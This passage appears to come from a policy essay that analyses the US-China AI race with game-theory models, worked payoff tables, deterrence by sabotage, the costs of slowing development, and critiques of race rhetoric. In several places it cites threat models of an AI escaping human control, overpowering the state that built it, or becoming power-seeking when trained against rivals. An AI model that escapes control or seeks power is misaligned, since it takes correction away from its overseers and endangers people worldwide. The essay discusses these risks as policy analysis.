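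The conclusion therefore depends on the increase from 3 to 5, which represents an agreement that works. Two states that held back without an agreement would presumably still be in the row above. The conclusion also depends on the value of the prize. A state that values racing alone at 6 is back in a prisoner's dilemma, even with all the gains from cooperation.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also mention the possibility, left out of their tables, that human extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival. If that made a two-sided race worth less than 0, a state facing a determined rival would do better to let the rival race alone. They do not say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens, because they think no rival is. They think an American race might persuade China to start one.

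### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, but they start by granting the racers' assumptions. They suppose that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They then argue that these assumptions make racing dangerous:

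1. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds.
2. An AI able to defeat great powers could also defeat the state that built it, and the sudden jump in capability needed for such an advantage would leave little time to learn how to control it.
3. Whoever controlled the AI would have the same advantage over their own country's institutions.

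Therefore the assumptions that make the prize so large also make the race for it dangerous.

Katzke and Futerman consider how a state might escape the first danger. Its rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be nobody to race against. The state might keep its project secret, but huge data centres are hard to hide. Or the rival might not attack because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety. Better security could stop the rival from keeping up by stealing the leader's work, but that would give the rival more reason to attack.

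This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, who explicitly assumes a decisive advantage. It has little force against someone who wants American companies to hold most of the world market. Katzke and Futerman accept this, and distinguish seeking a general technological lead over China from racing to superintelligence.

In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Their payoff table matches their text only if the column player's payoff is listed first.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. They conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still make cooperation possible.

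The danger of a race is not enough to show that states would prefer mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman write that a non-negligible probability of war, loss of control or political upheaval is sufficient, but their own example shows that it isn't. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, an outcome it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about survival will build, because that is the smaller risk. It would prefer an agreement only if the agreement cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent.

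The example also gives no value to winning. If a state wants only to survive, and knows its rival will hold back, then any danger at all is a good reason to hold back too. But a state that also wants faster growth, new medicines or supremacy will accept some danger to get them. Let *d* be the chance of disaster, *L* the loss it would cause and *V* the value of winning. Leaving aside the cost of the race itself, a state whose rival is sure to hold back still prefers to race if

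(1 − *d*)*V* > *dL*.

If disaster is ten times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent risk is just enough to deter this state, but a 5 per cent risk is not. Rival states will therefore hold back only if the danger is large compared with the prize and their governments believe it is. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. A president who agreed with him would see little need for restraint, even if the real danger was as great as Katzke and Futerman fear.

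Trust also depends on inspection. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to detect cheating may also reveal enough to threaten a state's security. Katzke and Futerman expect less trouble with superintelligence because a project to build it would look different from ordinary civilian AI. By late 2026 that was doubtful. Companies train their commercial models in some of the largest data centres in the world, and one of those models might prove dangerous, so inspectors could not easily tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial work.

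### How a bigger prize changes behaviour

Economists have a theory of contests in which rivals use up resources trying to win. In the standard model, which Gordon Tullock published in 1980, each rival's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. If the prize is worth *V* to each of *n* rivals, and rival *i* spends *x*ᵢ out of a total of *X*, its expected gain is

*V* × *x*ᵢ/*X* − *x*ᵢ.

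Each rival keeps spending until another dollar would add less than a dollar to its expected winnings. Equal rivals reach that point when each spends

*x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

Two rivals each spend a quarter of the prize's value, or half in total. If the prize is worth 100, each spends 25 for an even chance of winning and comes out 25 ahead on average. Tossing a coin for it would have left each 50 ahead on average. Three rivals spend two-thirds of the prize's value in total, and ten spend 90 per cent. Doubling the value of the prize doubles the spending.

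Tullock's model treats everything the rivals spend as lost, which is too pessimistic for AI, because a data centre built for the race can also do useful work. But it shows how boasting about the prize can leave a country worse off. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to the United States and only 50 to China. The United States spends about 22, China spends about 11, and the United States wins two times in three, for an average net gain of 44. If an American president declares "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and persuades China that winning is worth 100 to it as well, both countries spend 25, the odds become even, and the American gain falls to 25.

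Rivals can also compete by giving up safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that each have a capability *c* and choose a level of precaution *s*, from 0 (certain disaster) to 1 (perfect safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and the winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a team values a rival's safe win no more than a disaster.

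Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can overtake by taking slightly more than Δ less precaution than the leader, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). The most precaution the leader can take without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake is therefore

*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's AI has only a 20 per cent chance of being safe. If enmity is 0.4, the chance rises to 50 per cent, and at 0.2 it reaches 100 per cent. The technology and the lead are the same in all three cases, and only how much the teams mind losing changes.

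Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams can also increase the danger, especially where taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, teams that know each other's capabilities take more risk on average, because those that are close know that cutting corners could decide the race. This complicates the hope that transparency will build trust. Inspectors who could confirm that a rival had stopped would help, but a leaderboard showing two laboratories a week apart might make both more reckless.

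The model leaves out some ordinary reasons for caution. A company that releases an unsafe product can lose customers or be sued, and some safety work makes an AI system more useful.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, but they show how the parts of the decision fit together. Suppose that a race has a 5 per cent chance of ending in a disaster that costs a country 1,000. If there is no disaster, the country has a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of losing to its rival, which it values at −100. Racing costs it 10. If winning is worth *V*, the expected value of racing is

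0.95 × (0.6*V* − 0.4 × 100) − 0.05 × 1,000 − 10.

This comes to −41 with a prize of 100 and 73 with a prize of 300. If the country lets its rival race alone and the risk of disaster stays at 5 per cent, it gets 0.95 × (−100) − 50, or −145.

We can add the two remaining cases by giving mutual restraint a value of 0 and assuming that a country racing alone wins unless there is a disaster.

| Value of winning | Both hold back | This country races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
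|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | −12.5 | −69.5 | −145 |
| 100 | 0 | 35 | −41 | −145 |
| 300 | 0 | 225 | 73 | −145 |

The danger is the same in every row. If winning is worth 50, the country is in a trust dilemma and would hold back if it were sure that its rival would too. At 100 it is in a prisoner's dilemma. It would race against a rival that held back, but would rather sign a treaty binding both to hold back than have both race. At 300 it would refuse the treaty. The first shift happens at a prize of about 63 and the second at about 172.

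The result of −41 depends mainly on the risk of disaster, which subtracts 50. If that risk were 1 per cent, racing for a prize of 100 would almost break even. The result of 73 depends on a prize of 300, and advocates of racing have done less to justify the value of the prize than any of the other numbers.

The result of −145 assumes that a rival will race anyway and that the risk of disaster is the same whether or not the country joins. Under those assumptions, racing for a prize of 100 beats letting the rival race alone by 104, even if the disaster meant a loss of 10,000, because the country would face the same chance of it either way. But a second racer may make both less careful. If the country's entry pushed the risk above about 15 per cent, the country would do better to stay out. Nobody has a good estimate of how much a second racer would add to the real risk.

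### Racing only to avoid losing

A country can have good reason to race even if it sees no value in winning. With a prize of 0, racing is worth −98 in the worked example, which is still much better than −145. Tullock's model gives a similar result, because spending depends on the difference between winning and losing. If winning is worth 0 and losing is worth −100, each of two equal rivals spends 25, as it would for a prize of 100.

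The risk that a rival will gain an overwhelming advantage is the strongest argument for racing, since a government can accept the argument without wanting to dominate anyone. It might prefer a treaty but doubt that its rival would keep one. If it trusted the rival and the rival then gained such an advantage, the government might never get a chance to correct its mistake. China's secrecy strengthens the argument, since a crash programme there might not be visible.

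Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, relies on this reasoning when he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic adds that a commanding lead for democracies would avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck" contest. The model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman supports that point, since a leader who is further ahead can take more precautions without losing the lead. Even Bauschard, who thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

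But the defensive argument justifies only as much racing as it takes to stop a rival from dominating. It also assumes that losing would be very bad, and anyone who doubts that the United States could achieve dominance should also be less afraid of Chinese dominance. If China's submarines and missiles would protect it from a country with better AI, American ones should protect the United States. Suppose that neither side could dominate the other, so that winning was worth only 10 and losing −10. Racing would then be worth −58.1 and letting the rival race alone −59.5, which is almost the same. The two countries' positions are not quite the same, because China's government might use a modest advantage more ruthlessly than a democracy would.

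Officials in Beijing can make the defensive argument just as sincerely. Because of this security dilemma, two countries can end up racing as if each wanted to rule the world, even if both only want to avoid defeat.

### Sabotage and speed

A rival that is falling behind could try to wreck the leader's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed basing deterrence on this threat. They call the system "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction. Every state would expect that if it came close to superintelligence, its rivals would respond with covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and as a last resort missile strikes on its data centres, so none would try to build it.

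In the worked example, a country that values winning at 100 gets 35 by racing alone because nobody interferes. If its rival could stop the project, the country would lose the 10 it had spent and gain nothing. Racing alone would stop being worthwhile only if the rival had a better than 78 per cent chance of stopping the project, so the threat would have to be highly reliable, though not certain, to succeed.

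Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the proposal deserves study but doubt it would stay stable. Chips and algorithms would keep improving, so a state might eventually build superintelligence without needing a huge data centre that rivals could attack. Leading projects would also get better at resisting hackers, perhaps by using their own AI to find security flaws, until missiles were the only threat left. A rival might then bomb the wrong data centre because of bad intelligence and start a nuclear war.

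Deterrence also works only if everyone already knows about it and believes in it. Even in the Cuban missile crisis, when Washington and Moscow both understood the danger, an American spy plane strayed over Soviet territory at the height of the standoff. Deterrence is harder with AI because a nuclear attack is easy to recognise, while no single step clearly separates ordinary AI development from an attempt at superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that states might train AI systems to act against their rivals, which could make those systems more likely to seek power. Deterrence might still gain time for safety research and negotiation, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say whether it would make nuclear war more or less likely than a race would.

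The political scientist Sarah Kreps has argued that faster progress could aid stability. This is plausible if the most dangerous period is when one country has a powerful technology and its rival doesn't yet. The quicker both have it, the less time either has to consider a surprise attack. But this works only if the follower keeps pace, which recursive self-improvement could prevent. Both sides would also have less time to find out whether their AI was safe.

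### The price of slowing down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI could soon speed up its own development beyond human understanding or control. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow", which amounts to a prisoner's dilemma. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing down together.

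OpenAI joined the calls for restraint in September. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes a statement that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes. That month, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with almost the same access as employees, and that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of AI. He wrote that this could be done without sacrificing the American lead, which amounts to saying that slowing down has no strategic downside. Parrack supports him, arguing that the American advantage lies mostly in compute.

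Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. In November Amodei called this delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If all six weeks came off that lead, they would use up between 12 and 23 per cent of it.

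Anthropic probably lost much less than six weeks of progress, because its other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that a model built by his group, the AI Futures Project, puts the likely delay to dangerous capabilities at only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic therefore kept nearly all of its lead, but the delay gave the world little extra time. The six weeks could still be worthwhile if they prevented a theft of the model.

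Amodei also wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. That is a more serious delay, with a greater downside if China does not slow down too.

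OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made their own proposal on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and say that countries have a growing stake in building the most capable systems. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. So they value human control above any lead, but a government can't work out from that how many months of lead to give up for a slightly smaller risk.

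In the worked example, suppose that slowing down cuts the country's chance of winning from 60 to 50 per cent and the risk of disaster from 5 to 3 per cent. If winning is worth 100, slowing down raises the expected value very slightly, from −41 to −40. If winning is worth 300, slowing down lowers it from 73 to 57, and the risk of disaster would have to drop to about 1.5 per cent to make up for the lost chance of winning.

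In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) puts a high value on winning and expects Amodei's plan to make it much less likely. He thinks a country can win either by supplying the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that the plan threatens both. His argument about open-weight models is the stronger one, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, so rules that require an owner to withdraw dangerous models could rule out open release. His argument about superintelligence holds only if slowing down would let China overtake, which is less likely given Parrack's figures.

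Lifland has nearly the opposite complaint. Like Barnett and Scher, he thinks making AI safe would take far longer than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to reach a deal with China. He would resume research only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and he would then go as slowly as he could without losing.

Chinese commentators object to the terms. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites experts who think that Amodei and his American opponents both want to contain China and preserve American technological hegemony. A state newspaper has obvious reasons to print this, but the objection is a real problem for payoff tables that give both countries the same reward for restraint, because if both slow down equally while the United States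 is ahead, China stays behind. An agreement worth 5 to Washington might be worth much less to Beijing unless it came with something else, such as more access to chips. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls, so under his plan China would accept second place in return for a lower risk of disaster.

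## The criticism that nobody has examined what winning is for

Any calculation about whether to race needs a value for winning, and critics often complain that governments have never worked one out. *The Role of the Middle East in the US-China Race to AI* (Carchidi and Soliman, 2024) warned that the United States had no explicit idea of what AI supremacy would be, and that this could undermine its long-term strategy. Critics often mean different things by this complaint. Some think the race has no finish line, while others think the prize is prestige, which officials present as security. Still others think that talk of a race mainly benefits those who promote it, or that it creates the rivalry it is supposed to describe. Someone can accept one of these criticisms and still reject the rest.

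### A race with no finish line

Arbel and Tokson made the fullest case against the idea of a finish line in May 2026. In premises, it runs:

1. A country wins a race only if it reaches a point after which its rivals can no longer change the result.
2. In AI there is no such point, unless one country permanently disables the other.
3. The United States does not intend to permanently disable China.

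Therefore the United States is not in a race that it can win.

Arbel and Tokson list three ways to disable a rival permanently. A country could conquer it, destroy its ability to do AI research (which would take widespread destruction and constant monitoring), or threaten it with annihilation so credibly that it submitted for good. They think such an attack on a peaceful competitor would be a moral abomination, but their argument doesn't depend on that. If officials have a war of domination in mind, they should tell voters, who are unlikely to guess it from a phrase like "speed wins". If they have no such war in mind, a lead in AI is like a lead in any other industry. It is worth having, and a government should weigh it against the dangers, as it does with prescription drugs and cars.

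The second premise is a little too strong. The Cold War had no finish line either, but it ended when the Soviet Union broke up, without the United States conquering anyone. Most people would call that a win. Arbel and Tokson could answer that the win didn't last, since Russia kept its nuclear weapons and is a rival again.

A more serious objection is that a country can lose a contest that nobody can permanently win. From 1889 Britain's policy was to keep a navy at least as strong as the next two largest combined. Britain could not end that contest by building more battleships, because other countries could always build more too. But Britain could have lost it, because by 1914 it imported most of its food, and an enemy that controlled the surrounding seas could have starved it into surrender. Winston Churchill later described Admiral Jellicoe, who commanded the main British fleet, as the only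 man on either side who could lose the First World War in an afternoon. The R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* applies similar reasoning to AI, arguing that if the United States fails to spread its technology abroad, China will almost certainly build the foundations of a world that runs on AI.

Arbel and Tokson can accept this, because they agree that an American lead is worth protecting. But the naval comparison does not support a sprint. Sprinting makes sense when a race will soon be over, whereas Britain had to build ships for decades and could not sacrifice everything else to one year's programme. When Pete Hegseth ordered AI into military systems, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That is much easier to believe if the contest is about to end and nobody can make up for a delay afterwards. If the contest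 goes on indefinitely, the United States could recover from many delays, while an army that had come to depend on unreliable AI would have to keep dealing with its failures.

### Prestige presented as security

Status is a country's rank in other people's minds. Like dominance, it is a positional good, since only one country can be first. If every country doubled its spending on prestige, they would all be poorer and the ranking might not change. Security is different because two countries can both be safe. Status also needs an audience, so a government that wanted prestige would have to show off its best AI system, while one that wanted only security might hide it.

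The argument that the AI race is really about prestige has these premises:

1. Officials describe success in AI mainly as a rank, such as being "number one".
2. Coming first does not in itself make a country safer.
3. Officials ask the public to accept the expense and danger of racing for the sake of security.

Therefore the public may be paying for prestige while believing that it is buying security.

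The Action Plan is open to this criticism because it takes the space race as its model. On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Eight days later, President John F. Kennedy, who had decided to win but had not yet chosen a contest, asked his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, whether any space programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win". The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun recommended a Moon landing, because it would take a rocket about ten times as powerful as anything the Soviet Union had, so the Soviet head start would count for little. In November 1962 Kennedy told James Webb, who ran NASA, that everything the agency did should be tied to reaching the Moon before the Russians. He added that otherwise the country shouldn't be spending so much, because "I'm not that interested in space."

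The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion at the time, or well over $250 billion in today's money. At its peak, NASA received more than 4 per cent of the federal budget and some 400,000 people worked on Apollo. Three astronauts died in a fire during a ground test in 1967.

In return the United States got 382 kilograms of lunar rock and soil from six landings, and the young microchip industry got one of its first big customers. Perhaps 600 million people watched the first landing, in July 1969, and for many of them it settled which country had the better technology. It is harder to find anything another government did because Americans had landed first. North Vietnam kept fighting, and the Soviet Union went on building missiles until it had as many as the United States. The Soviet Union had also been trying to reach the Moon, but its rocket failed in all four test flights. Losing seems to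 have done the country little lasting harm. It gave up, turned to space stations and denied until 1989 that it had been racing.

The Moon race would be a poor model for AI even if AI had an equally visible finish line. A Moon landing has few uses, so the Americans stopped after six and the Soviet Union saw little point in making one of its own. AI has many uses, so both the winner and the loser would have good reason to continue. Apollo's dangers also fell mainly on its crews, whereas an AI that escaped control could harm people in countries that had never entered the race. Finally, Congress could restrain the government agency that ran Apollo by cutting its budget, but it has no such easy way to stop several private companies that raise most of their own money.

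Defenders of prestige can reply that the second premise overlooks how countries get influence. The political scientist Robert Gilpin called prestige the everyday currency of international relations, because a state with a reputation for strength can often get its way without using force. In 1960 alone, 17 African countries became independent, and their governments had to choose whose engineers, loans and weapons to accept. Kennedy had reason to worry that they would choose whichever side seemed likely to dominate in the future. A government choosing an AI supplier today may also prefer the country it believes is ahead, and so may a talented engineer thinking of moving abroad.

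This is a good reason to want some prestige, and a government can weigh it like any other foreign policy expense. In May 1961 Webb and the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, recommended a Moon landing to Kennedy explicitly for national prestige, and described such projects as "part of the battle along the fluid front of the cold war". Kennedy could then judge whether that was worth the money. He apparently had some doubts, because in September 1963 he proposed to the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together. If officials describe a prestige project as a matter of survival, nobody can make that judgement, because almost any expense seems justified.

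There may also be safer ways to earn prestige. Arbel and Tokson want the United States to be known for AI that is unusually useful, reliable and safe. That reputation would probably attract allies and customers too, and a country could earn it without cutting corners.

### Who benefits from talk of a race

Another criticism concerns the people who tell governments that there is a race:

1. AI companies gain contracts, investment or lighter regulation when officials believe that the United States is racing China.
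2. Officials depend heavily on those companies to tell them how the race is going.
3. People who gain from a claim, and who know more about it than their listeners, often exaggerate.

Therefore officials should be suspicious of what the companies tell them about the race.

Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces in detail how companies used the race with China to promote policies on export controls, military contracts and regulation. Liu drew on the study for a Transformer article, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, whose evidence includes advertisements, testimony to Congress, lobbying papers, government contracts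 and the careers of officials.

In one of the earliest cases, in 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The next year, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI". In its written advice on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal,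 including looser copyright rules for training data.

Military suppliers had the most direct interest in the race argument. Scale AI's Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. These cases show that companies used the argument and that money followed. They don't show how much of that money would have come anyway, since the Pentagon had its own reasons to want AI.

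Companies also draw opposite conclusions about how to win the race. Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world, while Anthropic argues that America must keep the best chips away from China. Each company's plan suits its business, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese models. President Biden's policy was closer to Anthropic's view, and President Trump's has been closer to Nvidia's.

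AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the framing "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them patronage from their own government and perhaps from others. The companies may have another reason to talk about China. A critic of the race narrative, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, writes that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. A company that does not want to slow down would find it easier to tell the public that China might overtake America than that an American competitor might overtake the company.

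None of this makes the claim false. A company that builds flood defences profits from flood warnings, but the warnings may still be correct. Liu accepts that some people who warn about China are sincere and have legitimate concerns. Race talk also came from outside the companies, including from Putin, who presumably had no financial interest in Scale AI's contracts.

The critics also have interests. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic, and under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it also funded two of the research institutes that Liu thinks shaped Biden's policy. The article discloses this. In June 2026, People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) discussed a Wired report about a group linked to technology investors that was stoking fears about China. People's Daily belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, which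 would prefer Americans to worry less about China.

Officials would therefore do better to check what each side claims than to compare motives. They could have investigated Wang's figure for Chinese spending and Altman's report of a secret Chinese project. But nobody can check a slogan such as "America Must Win the AI War", which Wang put in a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's inauguration. Because the slogan leaves winning undefined, a lobbyist can use it to support almost anything. Samm Sacks, who studies China's technology policy at the think tank New America, told Liu that it was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

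### Whether race talk creates the race

The most worrying possibility is that talk of an AI race could bring one about. This criticism goes back to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018). They examined the risks of describing AI as a race and of an actual race, including less care over safety and a greater chance of conflict, and suggested descriptions that might encourage cooperation. But they also wrote that the talk reflected real changes, because companies were competing for a small number of talented researchers and China had announced ambitious goals. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) argued more bluntly that the idea of an AI arms race was mistaken and created significant new risks.

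In its later form, the argument is that words alone can set off a security dilemma:

1. When one government says that it is racing for dominance in AI, others reasonably infer that it wants to dominate them.
2. They respond by building AI faster and cooperating less.
3. The first government takes their response as proof that it was right.

Therefore talk of a race can produce a race that nobody would otherwise have started.

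Arbel and Tokson call such a belief a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true through the actions it inspires. Liu's article contains a small piece of evidence for it. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released the Action Plan. A Chinese participant pointed out that its opening line about "global dominance" made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This was only one remark, but it suggests that such language may weaken the people in a rival country who are most likely to favour restraint.

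Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls and China's responses make each other more aggressive. Rhodium Group expects a cornered China to look for other ways to pressure the United States, possibly around Taiwan.

The most detailed study of how people talk about an AI race is Liu and Widder's, which they summarise in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (2026). (This is Shuxian Liu, not Yi-Ling Liu.) They compared what people wrote about DeepSeek in the months after it released R1 in January 2025. Their sources were US government texts, the website of China's state news agency Xinhua, the American forum Reddit and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu.

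DeepSeek had trained its model on Nvidia's H800, a chip with reduced specifications that American export rules allowed Nvidia to sell to China. American officials saw DeepSeek's success as evidence that the controls leaked, while Xinhua took it to show that they had failed and argued that sanctions only forced Chinese firms to innovate. Engineers on Zhihu cheered the model but noted that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Reddit users connected the chip with the recent sharp fall in Nvidia's share price.

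Liu and Widder conclude that commentary about the AI race helps create the race it describes. In their account, claims about a race justify spending and restrictions, and people then cite the results as proof of the race. Export controls led Nvidia to make a weaker chip, a Chinese laboratory did well with it, and American officials used that success to justify more controls. Similarly, investors and governments pay for data centres because they believe that better AI needs ever more compute, and the finished data centres then make the belief look correct. R1 seemed to need only a small fraction of the compute that people assumed its American rivals used, yet US officials responded by arguing for faster building.

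Liu and Widder's comparison of these texts shows convincingly that people drew four different conclusions from the same chip, so nobody had to see a race based on the facts alone. The comparison is weaker evidence that talk of a race caused the policies, because officials might have tightened export controls whatever they called the competition. People who discuss AI models on Reddit and Zhihu are also unlikely to be typical of the American or Chinese public.

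### The missile gap

The supposed missile gap of the late 1950s is a good test of this argument, because historians now know what both sides had. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, American intelligence thought the Soviets might have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, fed this fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers of its own, gave some of the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

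In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number may have been as low as four. The mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead had nevertheless helped to produce an arms race. Even though it was ahead, the United States went on to deploy 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. McNamara admitted in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans, the country would not have needed such a large arsenal. The Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for its weakness, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

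The false belief in a missile gap lasted about four years, until satellites let analysts count launchers. Analysts have no equivalent way to check a rival's progress in AI, because photographs can't show how capable a model is. A false belief about that progress could therefore last longer and lead to more spending before anyone corrected it.

But the same history supports those who think the rivalry comes before the talk of a race. The Soviet Union really was developing intercontinental missiles, and it had already confronted the United States over Berlin and Korea. The United States and China would disagree about Taiwan and trade even if nobody had ever called AI a race. China also has to respond to what the United States does, whatever American officials call it. If Washington kept its chip controls and described them as a safety measure, Chinese companies would still need to find other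 chips.

A government's words probably matter most when its actions could have more than one purpose, as chip controls can. Chinese officials then have to judge American intentions partly from what American officials say, and American officials have spoken of "global dominance". But Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, such as by letting Nvidia sell the H200 to China with conditions. So the United States may be alarming China by announcing a race for dominance that it is not consistently pursuing.

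### What a properly stated goal would include

A government could answer much of this criticism by stating its goal precisely enough for others to examine. It would have to say whom it wants an advantage over, in what, by how much, for how long and for what purpose. The closest official statement is the claim in the Action Plan's introduction that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. The table compares this statement with Britain's naval policy of 1889.

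| Question | Britain's naval policy | The Action Plan's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Over whom? | The next two largest navies, at that time those of France and Russia | Presumably every other country |
| In what? | Mainly battleships | The size of an "AI ecosystem", which could mean users, companies or data centres |
| By how much? | At least equal to both navies combined | "Largest", so any margin would do |
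| For how long? | Indefinitely, with a new count whenever rivals built more ships | No answer |
| To what end? | Preventing invasion and keeping the seas open for trade | Setting standards, and economic and military benefits |

The White House's sentence is better than a bare call for dominance because it gives a purpose and a testable reason to think that size would achieve it. The European Union has a much smaller technology industry than the United States, but companies around the world follow its data protection rules because they want European customers. A country can therefore set some standards without having the largest ecosystem. The country with the second-largest ecosystem would also enjoy many of the same economic and military benefits as the largest. And if the American ecosystem were only 1 per cent larger than China's, it is hard to see why that would decide who sets the standards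 or gets the benefits.

A precise goal may be unwise, but a government can tell when it no longer makes sense. Britain had aimed to match the next two largest fleets combined, but it could no longer afford to as the German and American navies grew. In 1912 Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, announced a new goal of 60 per cent more modern battleships than Germany. The White House could not revise its AI goal in the same way, because nobody would know whether the United States had fallen short of it.

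An American goal that answered all five questions might be for American companies to have at least three times as much AI compute as Chinese ones for the next five years, so that they can spend up to six months testing a dangerous model without China overtaking them. Critics could then ask whether three times is enough, what it would cost and how China would respond. They could also check whether the companies did the testing. If they didn't, the lead would have failed in its purpose. The United States had about nine times as much compute as China in late 2026, so a government with this goal would have to explain why it still needed to hurry.
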